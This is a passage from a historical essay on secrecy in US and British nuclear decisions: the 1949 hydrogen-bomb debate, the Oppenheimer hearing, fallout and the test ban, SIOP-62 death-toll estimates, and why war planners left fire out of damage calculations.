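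The group was small because Attlee chose whom to invite, not because of classification, since cabinet ministers were entitled to know state secrets. He later said that some of his colleagues were not fit to be trusted with secrets of this kind. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. The physicist Patrick Blackett was also concerned with protecting the nation, but he had written to the government in 1945 that a British bomb would make the country less secure. Attlee dismissed him as a layman in political and military matters.

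In May 1948 the defence minister told Parliament, in reply to a question, that Britain was developing atomic weapons. No debate followed. The government had asked editors not to print details, which may explain some of the silence, but members of Parliament were free to ask more and hardly did. Blackett published his wider views on atomic strategy in a book the same year. His 1945 memorandum appeared in 1974, in Margaret Gowing's official history. Lack of interest explains this case at least as well as secrecy does.

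### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later the AEC asked its scientific advisers whether the United States should start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years. Once the designers had solved ignition, they could make the bomb as powerful as the means of delivery allowed by adding cheap deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

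None of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme. Six of them wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage, that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide, and that the country should never produce it. In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon a danger "to humanity as a whole". They wanted Truman to tell the public that building it was wrong and to invite other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought existing methods would probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

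The committee's report is strong evidence against the claim that people inside a secret system stop thinking about the human species. The committee's members had the highest clearances, and they explicitly put humanity first. They did so without opposing all nuclear weapons. In the same report they asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons usable on the battlefield, and they relied on the existing stockpile to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

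The advisers also recommended declassifying enough for a public statement of policy. The statement would name deuterium and describe the scale of the destruction, but leave out the ignition mechanism and the role of tritium, another form of hydrogen. So they thought the government could tell citizens enough to judge the weapon without revealing what a foreign designer needed to build it. The government did not adopt the proposal.

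The public found out about the hydrogen bomb by accident. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, describes a television programme about secrecy on 1 November 1949, two days after the committee finished. One guest, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, sat on Congress's atomic energy committee. Time reported that he told the audience the United States was trying to make a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima.

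Truman responded by ordering absolute secrecy. He took advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and AEC chairman David Lilienthal. Lilienthal and most of his commission opposed an all-out programme, but the military chiefs argued that a Soviet monopoly of the weapon would be intolerable. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for a few minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told that they could, and announced that day that American work on it would go ahead. His advisers had received the warnings about the danger to mankind, but fear of a rival outweighed them.

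Most of the public argument therefore came after the decision. On 12 February Albert Einstein warned on television that the bomb made it technically possible to annihilate all life. J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI then ordered a full report on him, according to *Einstein Opposes the H-Bomb* (Bush, 2013). Two weeks after Einstein's broadcast, four scientists discussed the weapon on national radio (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950, *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb*). Lilienthal, who had by then left the AEC, criticized them publicly. In the March issue of *Scientific American*, Louis Ridenour condemned the "bankruptcy of our secrecy policy" (quoted by Bunk). That same month the AEC burned the copies of the April issue that contained Bethe's uncut article. Gerard Piel complained that strict compliance with the commission's rules "would mean that we could not teach physics", according to *Scientific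 American*.

None of these critics could cite the advisory committee's report. Americans were free to discuss whether the hydrogen bomb threatened humanity, and did so on television, but they could not read that eight of the government's advisers had recommended against an all-out programme to build it.

Congress was little better informed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) began a staff study of the bomb and international control in the autumn of 1949 and published it the following year. Roebke found in a transcript that the committee was still trying to learn the size of the nuclear stockpile in 1951. Its members had a legal right to the number, but the secretary of defense, George Marshall, had refused to provide it on security grounds.

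### The removal of Oppenheimer, 1954

In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The letter of charges listed his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, signed the letter. He had forwarded Szilard's petition eight years earlier.

A three-man board heard the case behind closed doors in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified papers. The transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, shows that the commission's lawyer also refused to give Garrison the names of its witnesses in advance. Oppenheimer's own secret advice was now used as evidence against him. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, counsel pressed him on whether the 1949 report had opposed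 the super "at any time". Oppenheimer answered that the report had opposed it at that time, not permanently. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, objected that the board was letting a man be "pilloried because he had strong opinions".

The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one. Most of the commissioners said they were judging his character and associations, not his advice on the bomb. They had some grounds, because he had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But the board's majority had held his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. His consulting contract was also about to expire, so the commission could have ended his access by letting it lapse.

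Oppenheimer could still speak in public, but he could no longer read the files, which made his opinions on current weapons easier to dismiss. Control over clearances thus lets officials punish dissent without a criminal charge, though we cannot tell from one famous hearing how many other advisers were silenced this way. The evidence about less prominent people is only suggestive. The National Museum reports that few of the 1945 petitioners kept working on weapons, some because they could not get a clearance and others by choice. Postwar lists in the archives sort the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details with Szilard's petition, infers that officials drew them up for retaliation, but no order to that effect accompanies them.

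The hearing also made some of the classified material public. Oppenheimer read aloud Fermi and Rabi's sentence about the danger to humanity, and the AEC published the transcript in June 1954. By then the United States had tested hydrogen bombs. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision against him because the process had been flawed.

### Fallout and the test ban, 1954–63

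One of those tests had already started a different kind of debate. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about six megatons (equivalent to six million tons of TNT) and got 15, according to a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Its 23 crewmen sailed home ill, a Japanese newspaper published the story, and one died in September.

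The commission could not keep the bomb's design entirely secret, because it could not stop other people from collecting the ash. Japanese chemists analysed it and learned something about how the weapon worked. Outside scientists began to estimate how far fallout would spread in a war. The AEC published its own account in February 1955, almost a year after the test, and said that fallout had contaminated some 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival there might have depended on prompt evacuation.

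Fear of official reprisal persisted. Shapiro (1954) published *Experiment in Annihilation*, a long article on the bomb and its testing, under a false name because he feared the anti-communist campaigns of the time. Someone later read its opening lines in Congress without naming the source. But other scientists campaigned openly. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In St Louis, the physician Louise Reiss and other volunteers collected children's milk teeth and measured strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body takes up like calcium. Their results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen as testing increased.

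Two years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy defended it partly by speaking of children with cancer in their bones. The fallout campaign made such a treaty politically attractive, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments into wanting an agreement. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

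Openness helped most with fallout, the part of the danger that people could measure in their own children. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before. Public protest declined once the fallout did, even though the arsenals could still destroy the same cities.

### International control, 1946

The early plans for international control are the hardest case for anyone who blames secrecy. In March 1946 the State Department published a proposal, drawn up under Acheson and Lilienthal, for an international authority to run the world's uranium and thorium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Nations could then share atomic knowledge, because nobody could use it without material the authority monitored.

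Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the United Nations in June. He told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", so the public debate centred on the survival of humanity from its first day. But he had added the conditions that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet government, which was building its own bomb, wanted to ban and destroy existing weapons first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

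Scientists continued to argue publicly about the 1946 proposals. One chapter of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), thought the proposals were still sound and blamed the American delegation for its take-it-or-leave-it attitude. Both governments' positions were public, but neither government trusted the other enough to move first.

The openness had limits. Soviet citizens could not discuss their own government's bomb, and the size of the American stockpile, about nine weapons in mid-1946, was secret even from most officials. Franck's group had also predicted that using the bomb by surprise would ruin trust. If they were right, secrecy had damaged the negotiations before they began. Nobody can test that, because no comparable negotiation followed a public demonstration.

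### What a handful of cases can settle

A single case can refute a general claim. The advisory committee of 1949 shows that cleared experts do not always overlook humanity, and the failure of 1946 shows that open debate is not enough to achieve control. Cases can also show how a process works, such as how a petition ended up in a filing cabinet, but not how often it happens or what Truman would have done with a better-informed public. GovAI's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a research summary, recommends treating the bomb's history as an account of a journey through a neighbouring country, not as a map of one's own.

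The decisions also differed in many ways besides secrecy. The bomb of 1945 was a wartime weapon, the control plans depended on Soviet agreement, and fallout harmed people in peacetime. The decisions were also not independent, since Oppenheimer, Acheson, Lilienthal and Szilard were each involved in several. If Oppenheimer had been a less persuasive chairman, the 1949 report might have been quite different.

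These cases are also a biased sample that favours decisions with eloquent dissenters. Historians know these decisions well because somebody objected in writing, the paper survived and an archive released it. A secret decision leaves no document like the Franck Report if every participant supported it, or if those who disagreed thought it safer not to write anything down.

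## Declassified war plans and the death tolls they contained

A staff has to write a war plan, so the plan leaves a paper record whether or not anyone objects to it. From 1960 the United States had one plan for general nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Officials calculated how many people it would kill, and their figures show whose deaths they counted.

### How the first SIOP was made

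In the late 1950s a small secret staff called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee reported each year to President Eisenhower on what a nuclear war would do to both sides. Its 1958 report described a war in which the United States answered a Soviet attack by bombing every city of more than 25,000 people in the Soviet bloc and China. The American bombs would have killed 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days. Eisenhower thought this was about enough destruction, and said there was a limit to the devastation human beings could endure. These details come from the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). The Archive, a private research group in Washington, has obtained much of this record through declassification requests.

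Eisenhower then asked which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. The subcommittee's staff compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and a combination called the "optimum mix". It recommended the mix because it expected the United States to "prevail" that way. Official policy defined prevailing as surviving as a nation while the enemy lost the will and ability to fight. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, noted in his diary that this would mean killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. The staff kept the study even from regular members of the subcommittee, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

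Eisenhower accepted the recommendation in February 1960. In August he gave the detailed planning to a joint staff at the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber force. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes how the planners listed targets, grouped nearby ones around shared aiming points, and assigned weapons until the calculated probability of damage reached the required level, usually 90 per cent or more. They aimed several weapons at the same point in case a bomber crashed or a missile failed.

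In February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, that the force needed would halve if the required probability were lowered from 90 to 70 per cent and double if it were raised to 99 per cent. McNamara also asked how many weapons the planners would use on a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with one 22-kiloton bomb. They said three of 80 kilotons each, with a combined explosive power about 11 times as great.

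The plan, known as SIOP-62 after the fiscal year, took effect on 1 April 1961. If the United States launched everything, it would send about 3,240 weapons against 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. About 150 of these points were in urban and industrial areas.

Several commanders objected to the plan. General David Shoup of the Marine Corps asked whether the planners could spare China if it was not fighting. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whom Burr cites, the head of the joint staff, General Thomas Power, hoped nobody would think of that because it would ruin the plan. Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese in somebody else's war was not a good one. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that the fallout could be "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the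 navy, came closest to asking what the war would do to humanity when he requested a study of worldwide contamination that would include the effects of Soviet weapons. Eisenhower told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him, but his term was nearly over and he left it in place.

### Who could read it

The planners created a special category, Extremely Sensitive Information, to keep the SIOP from people who had high clearances but no need to know. Kistiakowsky could study it only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving him exceptional authority. Burr thinks that civilian officials may never have seen the plan itself, which one writer described as a stack of computer printouts.

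The earliest press mention of the SIOP that Burr knows of is from December 1973, more than twelve years after the plan took effect. Details came out irregularly after that. In the summer of 1981 the navy opened Burke's papers under a rule for files more than 20 years old. Kaplan and the historian David Rosenberg, both then doctoral students, took notes by hand because the archive severely restricted copying. The navy closed the files again before either published his findings in 1983. It reopened some of them in 1996, then closed them again.

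Other releases depended on luck or persistence. In 2011 the National Archives and the CIA released several hundred documents for the fiftieth anniversary of a tank confrontation in Berlin, and one of them contained death tolls from SIOP-62. The National Security Archive needed more than 12 years to obtain summaries of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's reports.

### The estimates

The 2011 document is a June 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, written during a crisis over Western access to Berlin. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, published the report's figures. The full force would have killed about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. The smaller alert force, which could launch at short notice, would have killed about 80 million in the Soviet Union.

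On 20 July 1961, President Kennedy heard the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's account of a war that would begin with a Soviet surprise attack in 1963. That September, Carl Kaysen, an economist advising the White House, criticized the US nuclear war plan in a secret memorandum. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961) gives the losses as percentages of each population.

The largest figure comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a Pentagon consultant who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that in the spring of 1961 he drafted a White House question to the Joint Chiefs about how many people their war plan would kill. He recalled that their answers totaled about 600 million deaths.

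| Source | Estimated deaths | Period covered | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961, in Unredacted | Soviet Union: 80 million (alert force) or 108 million (full force); China: 104 million (full force) | Probably 72 hours | 2011 |
| Kaysen, September 1961 | Soviet Union: 37% or 54%; China: 10% or 16%; Eastern Europe: 1.4 or 4.0 million (alert or full force) | 72 hours | Released with deletions, date uncertain |
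| Net Evaluation Subcommittee, July 1961, in National Security Archive | Soviet Union: 67 million; China: 76 million; United States: 48–71 million | One month for the Soviet Union and China | 2014, in excerpts |
| Kaplan, from Burke's files, in Burr | Soviet Union and China together: 175 million (alert force) or 285 million (full force), plus 40 million injured | Not stated | 1983 |
| Ellsberg, on the Joint Chiefs' answers of 1961 | About 600 million in all the countries affected | Six months | 2017 |

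### Why the totals differ

The Joint Chiefs' report and Kaysen's memorandum give identical percentages and the same figure for Poland, 2,636,000. They almost certainly reproduce one calculation, so they are not independent evidence. The calculation also contains an error, because the report puts the full force's toll at 54 per cent of 217 million Soviet citizens, which would be 117 million, not 108 million. The familiar total of 212 million for the Soviet Union and China adds the 108 million to 104 million for China. Correcting the error would raise the total to about 221 million.

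Some of the differences come from how the war starts. Kaysen explains that the United States would need about 28 hours to prepare to launch the full force. The highest SIOP figures therefore apply to a war that the United States either started or had more than a day's warning of. The planners also made no allowance for the destruction of American bases. In the subcommittee's scenario, the Soviet Union struck first and the United States retaliated with what it had left. This probably explains why the subcommittee expected fewer Soviet and Chinese deaths over a month than the Joint Chiefs expected in three days.

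The death toll also depends heavily on the period counted. Kaysen's table covers only the first 72 hours of fallout and assumes that shelter blocks 60 per cent of it. He told his superiors that the true toll would be higher. In the subcommittee's 1958 study, the number of dead nearly tripled between the attack and the thirtieth day. The SIOP estimates also left out deaths from fire, and nobody had yet calculated what smoke might do to the climate.

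The last difference is which countries the estimates include. Ellsberg's account gives 275 million immediate deaths in the Soviet Union and China, rising to 325 million after six months. He adds about 100 million in Eastern Europe. Fallout would kill up to 100 million more in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and about 100 million in neutral or allied countries near the Soviet Union and China, such as Finland, Austria, Afghanistan and Japan. The sum is:

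325 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 625 million

Ellsberg rounds this to 600 million. The figure covers only deaths from American weapons, so Soviet retaliation would have added to it. The subcommittee's figures include American deaths and total between 191 and 214 million across its three countries.

Other evidence supports the Soviet and Chinese part of Ellsberg's total. Kaplan's 285 million dead and 40 million injured also add up to 325 million, as one would expect if most of the injured later died, though the match may be a coincidence. Ellsberg's figure for Eastern Europe is much harder to accept. Kaysen's table lists 4.0 million casualties there, 4 per cent of the population, which implies a population of about 100 million. On Ellsberg's numbers, nearly everyone in the region would have died. The table leaves out non-SIOP weapons and later fallout, but these would have to have caused 96 million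 deaths to explain the difference.

Nobody has found the document that Ellsberg described. It may still turn up, since Burr (2023), in *Cold War estimates of deaths in nuclear conflict*, notes that the National Archives has not yet processed many Pentagon records from the period. In 2011 Unredacted referred to an estimate, including deaths after six months, that Ellsberg had "compiled" himself, which leaves some doubt about who calculated the figure. The University of Massachusetts holds Ellsberg (1964), *Daniel Ellsberg handwritten notes on SIOP-62*, but its description mentions disagreements between agencies, not a death toll. Ellsberg's 600 million is the recollection of a well-placed witness and does not have the same standing as the Joint Chiefs' numbers.

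Later writers have added to the confusion. Burr's article originally gave Ellsberg's total as 275 million, which left out many of the deaths, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later corrected it. "Casualties" normally means the injured as well as the dead, but Kaysen used the word in his table and wrote "kill" in his text. Unredacted reported in a headline that the plan would kill 2.6 million Poles, but called them casualties in the article. The total in the headline of a 2019 press article, *335 Million Dead*, matches none of the estimates in the table.

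### What the public was told

Public hearings in 1959 included an estimate of American deaths in a nuclear war, but no counterpart to the secret estimate of 196 million dead in the Soviet bloc and China. In June of that year, a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy examined an imaginary attack on the United States with 263 weapons and a total yield of 1,446 megatons. It estimated that about 50 million Americans would die and 20 million would be seriously injured. In its secret report the year before, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had also estimated 50 million American dead, though it assumed a heavier attack of 2,186 megatons. A newspaper reader in 1959 could therefore learn roughly the same American death toll as the president.

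Officials did disclose the scale of enemy deaths, and at least once that of deaths in allied and neutral countries. In 1956 Lieutenant General James Gavin, the army's head of research, told a Senate subcommittee that a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union would cause several hundred million deaths. Depending on the wind, he said, the fallout would drift towards Japan and the Philippines or back over Western Europe. The subcommittee published his testimony that summer, and it made headlines. By early 1968 McNamara was publicly telling Congress that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population would be enough to deter an attack. But officials withheld the estimates for the plan in force, which would have let citizens ask why it would kill so many more people than McNamara thought deterrence required.

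Kaysen observed that internal evaluations of the SIOP "customarily" left out losses in the United States and allied countries, although officials expected at least 16 million American casualties. An official who read only an evaluation would have seen what the plan would do to the enemy but not how many casualties his own country might suffer.

In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a much fuller account, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which summarizes calculations by the Pentagon, the arms control agency and the intelligence services. If each side attacked the other's military and economic targets and people stayed where they were, between 35 and 77 per cent of Americans and between 20 and 40 per cent of Soviet citizens would die. The ranges are wide mainly because the agencies disagreed about how many people would find shelter and how many weapons would explode on the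 ground, where they produce more fallout. The office warned that most of what the calculations left out would raise the toll. It also expected millions more deaths, perhaps tens of millions, in the following months and years.

The public summary treated enemy deaths the same way as American ones, but it had no figures for China, Europe or neutral countries. The full report remained classified as Secret. The office had wanted to study purely retaliatory attacks by either side, but every government study available to it assumed that the Soviet Union struck first. Readers in 1979 had a rough estimate of the deaths but could not learn that the secret reports of 1962 and 1963 had included wars in which the United States struck first.

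Outsiders were slow to produce detailed estimates of their own. In *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (1986), Princeton researchers Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel said they were the first people outside the government able to calculate deaths and injuries from hypothetical attacks on the United States. The physics had been available for decades, but the calculations required combining it with data on population, weapons and winds.

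### What Kennedy and his advisers did with the figures

Kennedy was dismayed. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, remembered him saying "And we call ourselves the human race", possibly just after the July 1961 briefing. But Kennedy ordered those present not to reveal even the subject of the meeting. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reports that 44 people attended. In November *Look* magazine mentioned the briefing, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote Kennedy a point-by-point rebuttal of the article. The leak led officials to restrict access further, and only 11 people attended the next year's briefing.

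Burr told the Center that officials were "really afraid" of the public finding out. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) likewise attributes the secrecy of the estimates to the scale of the deaths. These are historians' judgments about motive. Kaysen, by contrast, recorded planners' worry that the Soviet Union might be tempted to attack if the United States made its plan more flexible and the change became known. That is a conventional security reason for secrecy, but it applies more to the details of the plan than to the total death toll.

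Kaysen used the death tolls to argue for a smaller war. He asked whether Kennedy would be ready to kill more than a third of the Soviet population because Soviet troops had defeated three divisions in Germany. As an alternative, he outlined a surprise American attack on 88 aiming points at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, which he estimated would kill between 500,000 and a million people. He admitted that if the Soviet Union hit American cities with even a few surviving weapons, between 5 and 13 million Americans could die.

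He also attacked the idea of "prevailing", writing that by the planners' logic the United States would somehow have won if it lost 30 per cent of its people and the Soviet bloc lost 60 per cent. The subcommittee reasoned this way for years. Its 1958 report projected 50 million American deaths but still found the "balance of strength" on the American side. The 1963 report concluded that neither country could avoid very severe damage, whoever struck first, and Kennedy called the result a stalemate.

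The projected death tolls affected policy. In 1962 McNamara persuaded Kennedy to reject the air force's request for weapons that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because the surviving Soviet missiles could still kill about 50 million Americans. The administration also pressed the military to make the SIOP less rigid. The next version let a president hold back some attacks, but one insider later described it as "five choices for massive retaliation". The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) argues that giving priority to destroying Soviet nuclear forces guaranteed the plan would remain "an instrument of overkill", because finding more Soviet installations led to demands for more warheads.

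People who saw the secret estimates were often horrified, and some tried to change the plan. This is consistent with the view that secrecy prevented a similar reaction among the public. Yet even full access did not lead officials to judge war plans mainly by whether humanity would survive. The arguments that changed policy were mostly about American losses and giving the president more choices. Shoup's objection on behalf of the Chinese and Burke's question about worldwide contamination had less immediate effect.

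### What is still withheld

The government has never released a complete Net Evaluation Subcommittee report. It also withholds the SIOP's target list and the joint staff's reply to Kistiakowsky's criticisms. In January 1962 Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs what the plan would do to Poland. Their answer was still classified as of 2011, although the plan's death toll for Poland was released that year.

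A target list might still reveal something about how the United States chooses targets, but many other deletions are harder to defend. Reviewers repeatedly removed the words "Sino-Soviet Bloc" from papers on SIOP-62, although it was no secret that the United States had aimed its weapons at the Soviet Union and China. They also cut a passage that Shoup had quoted from a policy the State Department had already published. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), on the second SIOP, is available in two versions, one mostly blacked out and the other mostly legible. Unredacted's *Declassification at the Pentagon* (2020) described a document from McNamara's files that reviewers had heavily censored, even though most of its contents had been in print for decades.

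The History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* reports that papers for a 1982 briefing of President Reagan predicted up to 80 million American losses from a Soviet attack. Burr writes that almost no other estimates from the 1980s onwards are available, and that the Pentagon still refuses to release some from the 1960s and 1970s. He could not establish whether the government still makes such estimates.

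## An organizational study: why war planners left out fire

The secret death tolls of 1961 left out fire, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, sought to explain the omission in her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004), using archives, interviews, unclassified reports and files released under FOIA. According to a summary by her research centre, CISAC, she concludes that skilled organizations concentrate on what they do well, leave out what they do badly, and so form a poor picture of the world. The case also tests Sissela Bok's argument that secrecy lets officials' mistakes persist.

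### How a mass fire works

In *City on Fire*, an article drawn from the book, Eden (2004) imagines a 300-kiloton weapon, about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. In the extract in Isegoria's *City on fire* (2004), most of the energy first appears as intense light, which heats the surrounding air into a fireball more than a mile wide. The heat sets fires across the city, and the blast wave then breaks buildings open, exposes more fuel and scatters burning material. Within minutes the separate fires merge. Hot air rises over the whole area and draws in cooler air from the edges, producing hurricane-force winds that intensify the fire.

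Everything within about 3.5 to 4.6 miles of the Pentagon would burn, according to the passage that Lefkowitz quotes in *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*. A circle of that radius covers roughly 40 to 65 square miles, the area Eden gives. Almost nobody there would survive, and even people in basements would die from heat or carbon monoxide. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004) gives the outer limit as 6.4 miles, but this must be a misprint for 4.6, because a 6.4-mile radius would cover about 129 square miles.

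Eden later wrote a similar article about New York with Steven Starr and the physicist Theodore Postol, whose work on fire she had relied on in the book. In the version on the website World Beyond War, they estimate where a fire would end by finding the distance at which a larger weapon would deliver as much heat as reached the edge of the burned area in Hiroshima. This assumes that a city of brick and concrete catches fire about as easily as Hiroshima's wooden houses did.

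Fire matters more as weapons get bigger. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive power. Heat spreads over a sphere, so if the air absorbed none of it, the distance at which it could start fires would grow with the square root. For a weapon 20 times as powerful, this gives:

- blast: 20^(1/3) ≈ 2.7 times the distance
- heat: 20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times the distance

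Air does absorb some of the heat, so the real advantage of fire is smaller and depends on the weather.

### Distance, area and deaths

Writers have applied Eden's best-known figure, "two to five times", to distance, area and deaths, but she used it for distance. Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her as writing that a firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage". Burr reports that she took the figure from a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that researched weapons effects, and that it referred to the radius.

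Area grows with the square of the radius, so fire that reaches twice as far as blast covers four times the area, and fire that reaches five times as far covers 25 times the area. Eden also gave a "very conservative estimate" that fire would double the damage. If damage means area, the fire would need to reach only about 1.4 times as far as the blast.

These multiples also depend on what counts as blast damage. A weapon can break windows many miles away but flatten concrete buildings only nearby, so the stricter the definition of blast damage, the further fire seems to reach compared with blast.

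Deaths do not rise in proportion to area, because fewer people live on the outskirts than in the centre, the blast has already killed many of those closest to the explosion, and fires from neighbouring weapons overlap. Daniel Ellsberg nevertheless argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that including fire would "surely" have doubled the death toll of the 1961 war plan. In the passage that Milan reprints in *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates*, Ellsberg put the new total at a billion or more, a third of the people then alive.

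Including fire could have doubled the estimated death toll in some countries but not in others. The Joint Chiefs expected the full force to kill more than half the Soviet population, and Ellsberg's figure for Eastern Europe included nearly everyone there, so neither toll could double. About a third of his total came from fallout in countries that the plan did not target, where American weapons would have started no fires. In China, where the Joint Chiefs expected a much smaller share of the population to die, the toll could have doubled. Fire would also have killed some people who would otherwise have died of fallout within six months, so it would have added proportionally more to the Joint Chiefs' three-day toll than to Ellsberg's six-month one. The official figures were probably much too low, but Ellsberg's estimate of a billion deaths combines a recollection with a guess.

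### How planners came to count only blast

Eden traces the omission to the precision bombing doctrine that American air planners adopted before the Second World War. They wanted to destroy particular targets, such as a factory, so they needed to know how much force would knock down a given structure. She calls this approach an "organizational frame", meaning an organization's settled way of defining and solving problems. Eden explains in *Response to My Critics* (2006) that an organization's goals determine which experts it recruits, and the air force's goals called for experts on blast.

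After the war, American survey teams went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to measure blast damage. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent decades studying nuclear explosions for the government, later reviewed their reports. Brode (2005) recalls in *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to *Physics Today*, that several of the authors were annoyed that fire had made the blast damage harder to assess. They still recorded the fire damage in detail. But the engineers who developed the early targeting methods were experts on how structures respond to force, and had no comparable experts on fire among them.

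Weapons tests widened the gap. John Lewis, who worked on them from 1951, wrote in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that the researchers studied ignition separately from damage to structures. They also replaced the Japanese evidence with data from simplified test structures that did not burn. Before a test in March 1953, technicians made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so they could photograph the blast destroying it, and the pictures became famous.

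By the early 1950s, analysts in air force intelligence had turned the blast research into a system of "vulnerability numbers", which rated how well each kind of target resisted blast. Planners could use a target's number to work out how close a weapon of a given power had to explode. They had no corresponding number for fire, so they left it out of their calculations, even if they knew that cities burn.

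Several people inside the government saw the problem. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the air force's research organization, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would probably cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. In 1957 John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that criticized planners for ignoring "bonus" effects and concluded that smaller weapons could do the required damage if planners counted all the effects of a nuclear explosion. According to Morse, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

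The omission of fire damage drew more objections when the joint staff in Nebraska wrote the first SIOP in 1960. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates thought that counting only blast might have inflated the number of weapons required. George Kistiakowsky made a similar criticism to Eisenhower, and Admiral Burke told his senior officers it was "certain that there will be many firestorms".

The joint staff answered in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and argued that Nagasaki had not had one. Postol disputes this. He calls Nagasaki "Hiroshima in a fireplace", because the valley sides acted like the walls of a hearth and the rising ground like a flue. The staff's position also helped to perpetuate itself. Planners left fire out because nobody could predict it reliably, and they then had little reason to pay for better predictions.

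### The attempt to add fire

In the late 1970s Brode began to argue that a nuclear explosion lights so many fires at once that their combined effect is predictable. The Defense Nuclear Agency paid him and his colleagues to develop a method of predicting it. In a 1983 report, he and Richard Small conceded that weather and civil defence made the outcome uncertain, but argued that predictions of fire could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions". Their work made it possible to give targets a vulnerability number covering both blast and fire.

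The joint staff nearly adopted the method in the early 1990s. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, its deputy director, then ended the research. He doubted that fire was predictable and did not think the staff needed to measure it, because "fire is gravy". His reasoning makes sense if the number of weapons is fixed and the only question is whether they will destroy enough, but the extra destruction matters when deciding how many weapons a country needs or estimating how many people they will kill.

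Brode's physics also had critics. Eden acknowledges that another group of fire researchers, who modelled how flames spread, thought firestorms were unpredictable. Brode and Postol had convinced her, so she wrote the book as if the science were settled, while admitting that they could be wrong.

### The dispute over the planners' reasons

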